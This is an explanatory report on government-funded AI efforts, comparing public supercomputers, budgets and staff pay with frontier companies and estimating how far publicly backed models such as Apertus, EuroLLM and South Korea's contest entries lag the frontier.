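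Long-term public funding worked for Airbus because airliners sell for decades. Boeing's 737 entered service in 1968 and is still in production, in updated versions, so a late entrant with a good design had time to earn back its costs. A language model may have only a year to do so. Guaranteed customers are easier to reproduce, since ministries could order a public model as Air France ordered the Airbus. But airlines also wanted a second strong supplier to keep Boeing's prices down, and AI buyers already have several strong suppliers.

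### The Human Genome Project and Celera

In genetics, a private company tried to overtake a public project that was ahead. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* puts its cost at $3 billion. In February 1996, with 99 per cent of the work still to do, about 50 scientists and funders met in Bermuda to discuss how to divide it. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, two leaders of the worm genome project proposed immediately releasing every stretch of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters. Some delegates worried about "sloppy stuff", but the project adopted immediate release and a pledge not to seek patents.

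In 1998 Craig Venter, whose institute had taken part in the public project, founded Celera Genomics. He promised to finish within three years, four years before the public project, and to sell access to databases. The public side asked for more money and switched to producing a rough draft first, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Both sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in 2001. Celera eventually put its sequence in the public database, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (Morgan, 2011). Morgan helped manage the public project for the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for a large part of it.

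Celera would probably have produced some version of the human genome without the public project, though the version it published also used the project's data. The public money most clearly affected who could use the result and at what price. It may have had less effect on when the genome was sequenced, and competition from Celera seems to have sped up the public laboratories.

The Human Genome Project could fall behind and still finish because the genome did not change. The work was also easy to divide. Japanese laboratories worked on chromosomes 21 and 22, among others, while a team in Massachusetts took 9 and 17, and each centre listed its plans on a shared website to avoid duplication. An AI training run is much harder to split between institutes because its chips have to exchange results every few seconds.

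AI projects can share data, but this does not particularly favour the public side. Celera could download the public genome data every day, while the public laboratories could not download Celera's. Frontier firms can likewise read everything the Apertus team publishes while publishing little about their own methods. Training text is the closest equivalent to the genome. Each country could collect and clean text in its own languages and share it with everyone. If frontier firms used it too, their models would at least improve in Lao and Khmer.

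### Selection, small numbers and speed

We cannot tell from TSMC and Airbus, or from the famous state computing programmes, how often such projects work. A base rate has to count JESSI and Quaero as well. The statistical studies do include weak consortia, but they have a related problem because membership was not randomly assigned. Irwin and Klenow tried to get round this by using company size, which was unrelated to research intensity before SEMATECH but might have influenced who joined. However, size predicted membership too weakly to help.

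AI's pace is another difficulty. Half of the Japanese consortia lasted between four and eight years, and some of their strongest effects came after they had ended. At the pace scaling01 estimates, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete would grow about 4,000-fold in four years. A joint project that produced results in its fifth year would be improving methods that frontier firms had long since replaced, unless it had worked on something basic enough to last.

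South Korea's model contest, in which the government backs some teams and drops others, is a limited test of how much public money matters. The judges keep the teams they think are strongest, so a later gap between winners and losers would reflect the judges' choices as well as the money. Researchers usually address this by comparing applicants who only just won with those who only just lost, but that takes dozens of applicants near the line, and South Korea chose only five teams and kept three.

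## Money, compute and staff compared

The inputs to a public AI effort (computing power, money and skilled people) are easier to measure than what the public money adds. The gap between governments and companies is widest in computing power. In November 2026 the largest company data centre had about 46 times the AI capacity of JUPITER, Europe's most powerful public supercomputer. Governments have announced much larger machines, but most are not running yet, and some have little funding.

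### Converting chips to one unit

One chip from 2025 does the work of two or three from 2022, so chip counts are misleading. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that many developers used for training in 2023 and 2024. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can carry out each second by the H100's figure of about 2 quadrillion. These operations are low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for much of the work in a language model.

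Nvidia's GB200, for example, counts as about two and a half H100s on this measure. Epoch AI lists a planned cluster of 150,000 of them at about 380,000 H100 equivalents. The measure leaves out memory and the network that links the chips, so clusters with the same rating can train a model at different speeds. Epoch AI warns that the conversion doesn't perfectly reflect real performance.

### JUPITER against Colossus 2

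In September 2025, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, inaugurated the JUPITER supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. JUPITER has approximately 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip that has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so JUPITER has about 24,000 H100 equivalents.

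Colossus 2, in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1,112,000 H100 equivalents, the most of any site it tracks. That is 46 times the first figure.

The JUPITER figure is fairly firm and can be checked against published speeds. HotHardware's *Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER Goes Live With 24,000 NVIDIA Chips* reports more than 40 quintillion AI operations per second, equal to the output of at least 20,000 H100s. EuroHPC's own figure of up to 80 quintillion would equal 40,000 H100s, but it probably includes multiplications by zero that the chip can skip, a common way for manufacturers to double a headline speed. Using 20,000 and 40,000 in place of the chip count gives ratios of 56 and 28.

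Electricity gives a second check. Colossus 2 can draw about 946 megawatts for its computers and JUPITER draws 11, a ratio of 86. But the Colossus 2 figure is a capacity, and the JUPITER figure looks like actual use. Epoch AI says large sites typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, which would lower the ratio to between 52 and 69.

The Colossus 2 figure is an outside estimate based on satellite pictures, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. If the compute estimate is equally uncertain, the ratio probably lies between 33 and 65. Most of these checks give a ratio between about 30 and 65, and the best single guess is 46.

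The ratio compares whole sites, but a single training run doesn't normally get a whole site. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor, and all three need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. A third of the site, devoted to one model, would still provide 15 times JUPITER's full capacity. JUPITER also has to run climate simulations and materials research, so a language model would rarely get all of it either.

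The ratio has also changed quickly. When EuroHPC inaugurated JUPITER, the largest company site, Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, had 300,000 H100 equivalents, about 12 times as many as JUPITER. Ten months later Colossus 2 reached its present size. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a public machine that takes three years to plan and build would need to be about 35 times larger than first designed to keep its relative position.

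### What one project can get

Most public machines divide their time among hundreds of users, which matters as much as their size. The largest grants of time on EuroHPC's machines come through an "extreme scale" call, which is open to every scientific field, and to industry and the public sector. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* lists two deadlines for 2026, in April and October. A separate call for AI projects allocates time in node hours (a node is one server with several chips), and EuroHPC JU warns applicants that high demand may limit what is available.

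The most generous offer to a single AI team is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the European Commission launched in February 2026. The winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). It has to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks.

The announcement doesn't give EuroHPC's total capacity in H100 equivalents. If it is twice JUPITER's, or 48,000, the winner could use 1,200 chips, which makes 10.5 million chip-hours over a year. That is more than Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took combined. On these assumptions, a capable team could train a model as good as V3, which came out in December 2024, and have computing time left for experiments.

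Colossus 2 could do the same 10.5 million chip-hours in nine and a half hours. A team with so little computing time has to get most things right the first time, while a frontier firm can try a new method at moderate scale and, if it fails, try another the next day. The goal of the Grand Challenge is a model that beats the state of the art, but the computing time on offer is more suited to building one that follows it.

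### Who owns the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, finds that the share of total AI supercomputer performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The remainder is classed as mixed, which covers machines owned by both sectors and private machines for which a government paid more than a quarter of the cost.

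Public capacity grew 1.8-fold each year over this period, or about 34-fold over six years, which almost any ministry would regard as a success. But company capacity grew 2.7-fold each year, or nearly 390-fold over six years, so the public sector's share shrank even though its capacity grew, as happened to Europe's cloud providers.

The true public share may be lower than 15 per cent, since companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their machines. But governments can use more computing power than they own, because a public laboratory can rent chips from a company. The laboratory would then depend on the firms it is trying to catch up with, or at least on their suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

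### Running, funded and announced

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts government-backed AI projects around the world. Of these, 59 per cent are for infrastructure such as data centres, and 32 per cent are for models. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Some announced projects have signed contracts, while others are still hoping to find investors, so the table separates machines that are already running from those that are not yet running. Where an announcement gives only a number of recent Nvidia chips, each chip counts as two and a half H100s.

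| Machine or programme | Owner or sponsor | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | Running |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | Running |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | Running |
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC and Germany | about 24,000 | Running |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | Japanese state research institute | about 6,000 | Running |
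| Isambard-AI, Britain | British government | about 5,400 | Running |
| Solstice, Illinois | US Energy Department and companies | about 250,000 | Announced October 2025 |
| Government order, South Korea | South Korean government | over 125,000 | Announced October 2025 |
| AI Research Resource, Britain | British government | about 110,000 | Target for 2030 |
| One EU gigafactory | EU, member states and investors | 250,000 or more | Bidding opened July 2026 |

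The EU already has 19 "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, and 13 smaller "antennas" that give local firms access to them. The Jülich factory has about €55 million of public support, according to JARA's *Europe's AI Booster*, and adds a module that runs trained models over the internet.

The gigafactories are supposed to be large enough to train frontier models. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The EU and its member states would contribute about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but only about €1 billion is committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). That is about 3 per cent of the total.

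Even if fully funded, a gigafactory filled with GB200 chips would have less than a quarter of the capacity that Colossus 2 has now, and rival sites will probably be larger by the time it opens. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028. If a gigafactory opened that month with newer chips worth five H100s each, it would have about a seventh of Hyperion's capacity. All seven gigafactories together would nearly match Hyperion, but they would be in seven places, and a single training run is hard to split between distant sites. Private investors, who would provide two-thirds of the money, would also expect a return, so they would presumably want to sell most of the capacity.

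The American government has moved faster. Its Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department runs to apply AI to science, began in November 2025. By July 2026 the department was ready to start spending $5 billion (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). The chip maker AMD is building Lux and a second machine under a $1 billion deal with the department.

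Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux entered the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in 14th place. JUPITER is fifth on the same list. The ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it tests how fast a machine solves equations at high precision, and companies rarely enter their AI clusters. Although JUPITER gives Europe one of the world's five fastest ranked supercomputers, several dozen company sites have more capacity for training models.

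The Energy Department and Nvidia have announced Solstice, a 100,000-chip machine at Argonne National Laboratory that would be about ten times as large as JUPITER. The National AI Research Resource, by contrast, shares out time on machines that agencies and companies already own.

Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the main machine of the country's AI Research Resource and has 5,448 of the same chips as JUPITER. The government promised in 2025 to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. If the baseline is Isambard-AI, the expanded resource would have about a tenth of Colossus 2's 2026 capacity. South Korea's order belongs to a larger deal for more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, most of which went to companies such as Samsung and Naver. India chose to subsidise access instead of building a machine. By late 2025 its national AI mission offered about 38,000 chips of various kinds, which private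 cloud companies own and rent out at reduced prices. These chips suit many small users better than one large training run.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in bringing large-scale computing to its territory. Epoch AI expects the first part of a campus in Abu Dhabi to open in December 2026 with about 250,000 H100 equivalents, and the site to reach 2 million by 2028. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the state, owns the campus, but the listed user is OpenAI. A country can therefore host a frontier-sized machine without gaining the capacity to train its own frontier model.

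Companies have also announced more computing capacity than they have switched on. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) describes plans for a total of 1.44 million chips, and SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring them all online. The planned addition of 660,000 chips is 27 times JUPITER's chip count. But companies have a better record than public efforts of finishing such projects quickly. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

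### The cost of a frontier model

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives cost ranges for successive generations of OpenAI's GPT models, in 2023 dollars. Each generation costs about ten times as much as the one before. The figures from GPT-5 onwards were predictions at the time.

| Generation | One training run | The cluster behind it |
|---|---|---|
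| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |

A cluster costs more than a training run because the developer uses it for more than one run. The cost of a single run, which DeepSeek's admirers often quote, leaves out the cost of owning the cluster.

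The largest sites of 2026 have reached the scale in the GPT-6 row. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI estimates the cost of the New Carlisle site at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. Spread evenly over four years, that comes to about $2.2 billion for a three-month run on the whole site. Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour would add at most $170 million. A real run would probably use only part of the site and cost less, but the developer also has to pay for the experiments and failed attempts that come before it.

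Belfield's ranges are so wide that the outcome will probably fall within them. They assume that developers will keep buying more computing power because it remains worthwhile, though he noted that better algorithms could undermine this assumption. Building plans so far are consistent with his forecast. He expected a data centre of about 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Epoch AI tracks a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

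### National budgets and company spending

New Carlisle's cost works out to about $43,000 per H100 equivalent. The next table applies that price to several public budgets, as if each government spent its whole budget on chips, buildings and power connections. None does, so the last column is an upper limit. The dollar conversions are approximate.

| Public money | Amount | H100 equivalents it could buy |
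|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, planned public share | €10 billion | 270,000 |
| US Genesis Mission, July 2026 | $5 billion | 116,000 |
| Indian AI mission, five years | about $1.2 billion | 28,000 |
| French AI strategy, 2023–25 | €1.1 billion | 30,000 |
| British Sovereign AI Unit | up to £500 million | 16,000 |

France has the best-documented budget, thanks to its national audit court. Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) puts state spending at €1.3 billion between 2018 and 2022, but reports that nobody tracked it properly. For 2023 to 2025 the state programmed €1.1 billion, a third less than it had announced. By the end of June 2025 it had used only 35 per cent of that, or about €385 million, because most schemes were slow to start.

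The French government also failed to foresee the need for generative AI when it announced the second phase of its plan in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Officials then had to move money to it from other priorities while the overall budget shrank. A company can make the same mistake, but it can change its plans without negotiating between several ministries.

The court credits the strategy with strengthening research centres and computing facilities, and reports that France rose from 13th to fifth place in one international AI index in a year. More than 1,000 French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, much more than the state had budgeted for three years. Training a frontier model was never the strategy's main purpose, so it would be unfair to call the strategy a failure for not producing one.

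American companies spend far more than France. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks came to 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In an economy of about $31 trillion, that is more than $400 billion a year. France's spending from 2018 to 2025 equals a little over two days of that investment.

But a rich country can afford 1.4 per cent of GDP. In France that would be roughly €40 billion a year, enough to build a cluster like New Carlisle every year, and most governments spend a larger share on defence. A large state that fails to build a frontier cluster has therefore chosen to spend the money on other things, sensibly or not. The choice is harder for Switzerland or Singapore, where the same share would be a fraction of one leading company's spending.

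Companies may also be unable to sustain their current spending. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that pace. If investors became unwilling to fund this, the gap could narrow even if governments did no more. However, in a study of Anthropic two months later, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

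### Pay and recruitment

A government can buy chips at something like the market price, but its pay rules often stop it from paying market salaries. The American civil service's general pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and pays unusually well for a public body, advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, nearly eight times the institute's top advertised salary, before counting OpenAI's salaries. The awards vary widely between employees and their value depends on investors' opinion of the company, but a ministry has no shares to offer.

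Some public efforts avoid civil service pay scales. Contractors run most of the US Energy Department's laboratories, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, and employ the scientists there. The engineers who build South Korea's national models stay on company employment terms. Public bodies can also attract people who care about the work. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute and became its chief scientist. Recruiting this way is easier for an institute that needs dozens of specialists than for a model project that needs hundreds of engineers.

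Researchers often move to private firms after the public has paid for their training. Arthur Mensch did his doctorate at Inria, France's public computing institute, worked at DeepMind and then co-founded Mistral, now the country's leading AI developer. Many engineers left Taiwan's state institute for TSMC, as intended. Whether such a move counts as a loss depends on where the researcher ends up. The Cour des comptes lists as a success that France hosts more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country. Those centres also compete with public laboratories in Paris for staff.

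Higher salaries alone might not keep researchers in public laboratories, since they also need computers. The court counts more than 4,000 AI researchers in France. If they had JUPITER to themselves, each would have six chips, compared with about 250 each if a company divided the Abilene site among the same number of people.

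## What publicly funded models have achieved

Public teams have been training large language models since 2021, and test scores give a rough estimate of how far each model was behind the frontier. The best models from universities and public consortia in 2025 and 2026 scored about as well as Google's strongest model of late 2022. Models from South Korean companies with state support were much closer, about eight months behind the frontier.

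Most of the dates are based on two tests. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Developers have published MMLU scores for years, so it is easy to find when a frontier model first reached a given level. But the leading models now answer about nine in ten questions correctly, and their scores are too close to tell them apart. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines nine harder tests of office work, coding, science and factual accuracy. The company replaces its tests as models master them, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

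### Universities and consortia

The first large public attempt was BLOOM, released in July 2022. BigScience, a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The team wanted to openly reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and gave BLOOM 176 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Stanford researchers tested both and found that BLOOM answered fewer MMLU questions correctly. BLOOM was trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens, and developers were just finding out that models of that size needed far more text.

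Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, was trained on about 40 times as much data. Training ran for three months on more than 4,000 chips, according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first open and transparent AI model*. That is at most 9 million chip-hours. The electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that the model's 70-billion-parameter version answered 69.6 per cent of MMLU questions correctly after post-training. Google's PaLM had reached 69.3 per cent in April 2022, and its successor Flan-PaLM reached 75.2 per cent that October. The lag is therefore 34 months, or 41 if PaLM's slightly lower score counts as a match. The lag is slightly shorter on school mathematics problems, of which Apertus solved 77.6 per cent. GPT-3.5 had solved 57 per cent, and GPT-4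 reached 92 per cent in March 2023, 30 months before Apertus. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, put the lag at launch at around two years (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*), but these scores suggest it was longer.

Meta's Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters and is nine months older, scored 87.5 per cent on MMLU in the Swiss team's tests, so size doesn't explain much of the gap. Part of the difference comes from post-training. Most rival models, unlike Apertus, had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. The large version of Apertus also beat the 8-billion-parameter version by less than usual, so the larger training run may not have got the full benefit of its size.

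Early users of Apertus complained about basic errors. In Heise's *Apertus tested*, the model counted two e's in "strawberry", which has one. Version 1.5, from July 2026, added images and audio and improved the model's reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency that tried it in a search tool for citizens' questions, found it better but still weak at limiting its answers to what the sources supported, and had not used it for clients. The canton of Ticino does use Apertus, to translate administrative documents, and the model's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments. Apertus has also been downloaded four million times, but downloads are a poorer guide to use than deployments.

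EuroLLM, a consortium of universities and companies that trained on EuroHPC's machines, reported on its 22-billion-parameter model in February 2026. *Technical reports*, a set of lecture notes, lists the model's MMLU score as 69.8 per cent, almost the same as Apertus's, though it has less than a third of the parameters. The notes also give two scores for Apertus before post-training, 65.2 per cent measured by the Swiss team and 67.9 by the EuroLLM team, which shows how much such figures depend on who runs the test.

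OpenEuroLLM is the larger European project, with 20 institutions and a budget of about €37 million. *If open source is to win, it must go public*, a paper co-written by people involved in the project, reports that OpenEuroLLM has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. That is over three times what DeepSeek used to train V3, but an even split across the four machines would give each slightly less than V3 needed. So far the project has released small reference models, which the paper calls "still unremarkable" beside Qwen or DeepSeek.

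The Dutch GPT-NL project is smaller still, with a public budget of €13.5 million, and by June 2026 it was struggling to pay for further development, according to *Europe's AI Trap*, a critical blog post (Stevens, 2026). Its builders set out to use only data they had a legal right to use. That is one reason the project exists, but it also limits the text the model can learn from.

Japan's National Institute of Informatics, a public body, released a fully open model with 172 billion parameters in December 2024. The institute reported that the model beat GPT-3.5, then two years old, on Japanese-language tests.

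### Subsidised firms

South Korea has the best-documented programme for companies. The Korea Times reported that the government backed the five original teams with about 200 billion won ($136 million). The target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

In the first cut, in January 2026, the judges dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, while LG AI Research's team led with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) attributes Naver's elimination to a rule about originality. NC AI's team included ETRI, the only government-funded research institute in the contest. The ministry then changed its rules and admitted a start-up, Motif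 Technologies, through an extra selection round.

The four teams had new models ready by August. Motif's model scored 47 points, Upstage's 37 and SK's 35 (Kim, 2026). The best model in the world scored 63 at the time.

| Team | Model | Index score | Share of the leader's score | Second-round result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 75% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 59% | Advanced |
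| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 56% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 49% | Advanced |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best index score of any team. Its model, Motif 3, ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points in the evaluation, and the ministry seems to have divided each index score by four. This reduced Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four points, and even the best model in the world would have earned less than 16 of the 25. Tests with users produced a five-point gap between the first and last teams, enough to cancel Motif's lead.

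Motif objected and asked whether the testers had known whose model they were using (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry replied that it wanted models people would use and that the teams had agreed to the criteria. Favouring models people would use is fair for a programme meant to spread AI through industry, but it is a strange way to pursue 95 per cent of frontier performance, which would have required a score of almost 60.

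Motif had bought training data related to the index, which raises a separate doubt about its score. The company said it also did well in categories where the data did not help. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked for systematic memorisation or overfitting and found no evidence of either, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

The vice minister for science said in August that the gap with the world's top models had narrowed since the first round. In January, Korea's best model, LG's first K-EXAONE, scored 32 on an older version of the index, or 63 per cent of the leader's 51. Motif's 75 per cent is a clear gain, and the claim holds mainly because of it, but the ministry eliminated Motif on the same day as the statement. The best of the teams it kept had 59 per cent.

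Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that Artificial Analysis attributed Korea's clear third place behind the United States and China to local talent, public investment and the pressure of the contest. That is plausible, but LG and Naver were building large models years before the contest began, and Motif had been in it for only about six months.

India also backs companies. In April 2025 its government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and gave it the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, which could provide about twice the computing time used for Apertus. Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026 but compared it mainly with open-weight models of similar size, so its distance from the frontier is hard to judge. Japan's GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry started in 2024, pays part of the computing costs of many companies and institutes at once,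 an approach closer to the research consortia of the 1980s than to a contest for a national champion.

### State institutes and state shareholders

The Emirati laboratories came closest to the frontier in 2023. That September, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which it had trained for about 7 million chip-hours on Amazon's cloud. The model scored about 70 per cent on MMLU two years before Apertus did, so it lagged the frontier by only about 11 months. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models.

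Another family of models comes from MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's state-founded AI university. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* gives the university's 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 a score of 14 on the index version used in August 2026, compared with 22 for LG's first K-EXAONE, which was released at about the same time as K2-V2.

China's public laboratories looked strong in 2021. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. That count made the model seem more capable than it was, because it used only some of its parameters for any given word. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen worked with Huawei on the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α. The strongest Chinese models now come from companies. Some of the companies' founders had worked on WuDao, including Tang Jie of Zhipu and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, so the academy may have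 mattered most for the researchers it trained, as Japan's Fifth Generation institute did.

A Chinese state fund also took stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026, after both had released models within months of the frontier. DeepSeek had developed its models with money from the hedge fund that owned it. The stakes therefore cannot explain how the two companies caught up, though they may affect whom the companies answer to in future.

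Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model in September 2026 that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it, according to *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026).

### The lags compared

These are backward lags, counted to the release of the public model or of its score.

| Model and builder | Date | Result | Frontier model at that level | Lag |
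|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, research consortium | July 2022 | Below GPT-3 on MMLU | GPT-3, May 2020 | Over 25 months |
| Falcon 180B, Emirati state institute | September 2023 | About 70% on MMLU | Flan-PaLM, October 2022 | 11 months |
| Japan's 172-billion-parameter model, public institute | December 2024 | Above GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Up to 25 months |
| Apertus 70B, Swiss universities | September 2025 | 69.6% on MMLU | Flan-PaLM, October 2022 | 34 months |
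| EuroLLM-22B, research consortium | February 2026 | 69.8% on MMLU | Flan-PaLM, October 2022 | 39 months |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, subsidised firm | August 2026 | 31 on the index | Before GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Over 8 months |
| Solar Open 2 and A.X K2, subsidised firms | August 2026 | 37 and 35 on the index | About GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 8 months |
| Motif 3, subsidised firm | August 2026 | 47 on the index | After GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Under 8 months |

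Estimating the Korean lags requires converting scores between two versions of the index, because it changed between the two dates. GPT-5.2 led the older version in January with 51. LG's first K-EXAONE scored 32 on that version and 22 on the newer one. GPT-5.2 would score 35 on the newer version if it lost the same percentage, or 41 if it lost the same number of points. Upstage and SK Telecom score within or close to that range, Motif above it and LG below it. This conversion relies on a single model, so the lags could easily be wrong by a few months.

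The upper rows have a different weakness. EuroLLM-22B is small by design, and no company would try to reach the frontier with a model of that size. Its 39-month lag measures how far behind a user would be after switching to it from a frontier model, more than how good its builders are.

The difference between public teams and subsidised firms is too large for measurement error to explain, and state computing time doesn't explain it either. Each Korean team had about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026. At two and a half H100s per chip, that is about 8.4 million H100-hours over six months, nearly the same as the upper limit for Apertus. But the Korean companies could add their own chips, engineers and data. They also started their latest models about a year after the Swiss team, when more of the leading developers' methods were public, and they were aiming for a high score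 on the index, which was not the Swiss team's goal.

Selection also plays a part, since the government chose firms that were already good. Public or charitable builders need not lag by three years. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its data and code as the Swiss do. Its OLMo 2 model, which came out six months before Apertus and has fewer than half as many parameters, scored 77.9 per cent on MMLU in the Swiss team's tests. OLMo 2 concentrated on English, which helps on an English test, but its score still suggests that openness accounts for only part of Apertus's gap.

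### Open data, legal compliance and language

The Swiss team, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, accepted some loss of performance in exchange for cleaner data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what not to copy. The team applied the objections in place in January 2025 to older collections, deleting pages even if the owner had not objected when they were collected. They also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

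To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team used a method called the Goldfish objective. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a passage. The Goldfish objective skips a fraction of these predictions during training, and it skips the same ones each time the passage comes up. The model can learn the gist and style of the text, but its word-for-word recall has gaps. The team found that this suppressed verbatim recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

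People who build on Apertus value its transparency. AI Singapore used it for a version of SEA-LION because the team could see exactly what the training data were, and Artificialy recommends it for sensitive documents. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries of training data that EU law requires. It gave the first Apertus 93 per cent for transparency, the highest mark in its initial round. The summary for version 1.5 got only 54 per cent, according to AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, partly because it mentions crawlers without describing how the team used them.

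The evidence for a language advantage is weaker than the publicity suggests. Apertus scored highest of all the models tested on multilingual versions of two common-sense tests, ahead of Llama and Qwen models of its size. But on the Apertus team's own test of Swiss regional knowledge, written in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh, it scored 67.2 per cent against 74.3 for Llama 3.3. Meta had made no special effort for Switzerland, so Llama probably scored higher because of its broader general knowledge.

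Publicly funded models look better at translation. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's four national languages, and Ticino's migration office needs a system that can handle personal documents in many languages without sending them to an American company. These are judgements by customers and suppliers rather than controlled tests, but they had alternatives.

A domestic developer doesn't automatically produce a model that is good at the domestic language, even if the model scores well on general tests. *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that when users of test versions asked for the Korean national anthem in July 2026, Motif's model put stray English words into the lyrics and Upstage's invented a fourth verse. These were the two highest-scoring models in the Korean contest. A team has to collect text in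 the language and check the model's answers, which it can also do when adapting a foreign model. The Hong Kong company Votee says it trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000.

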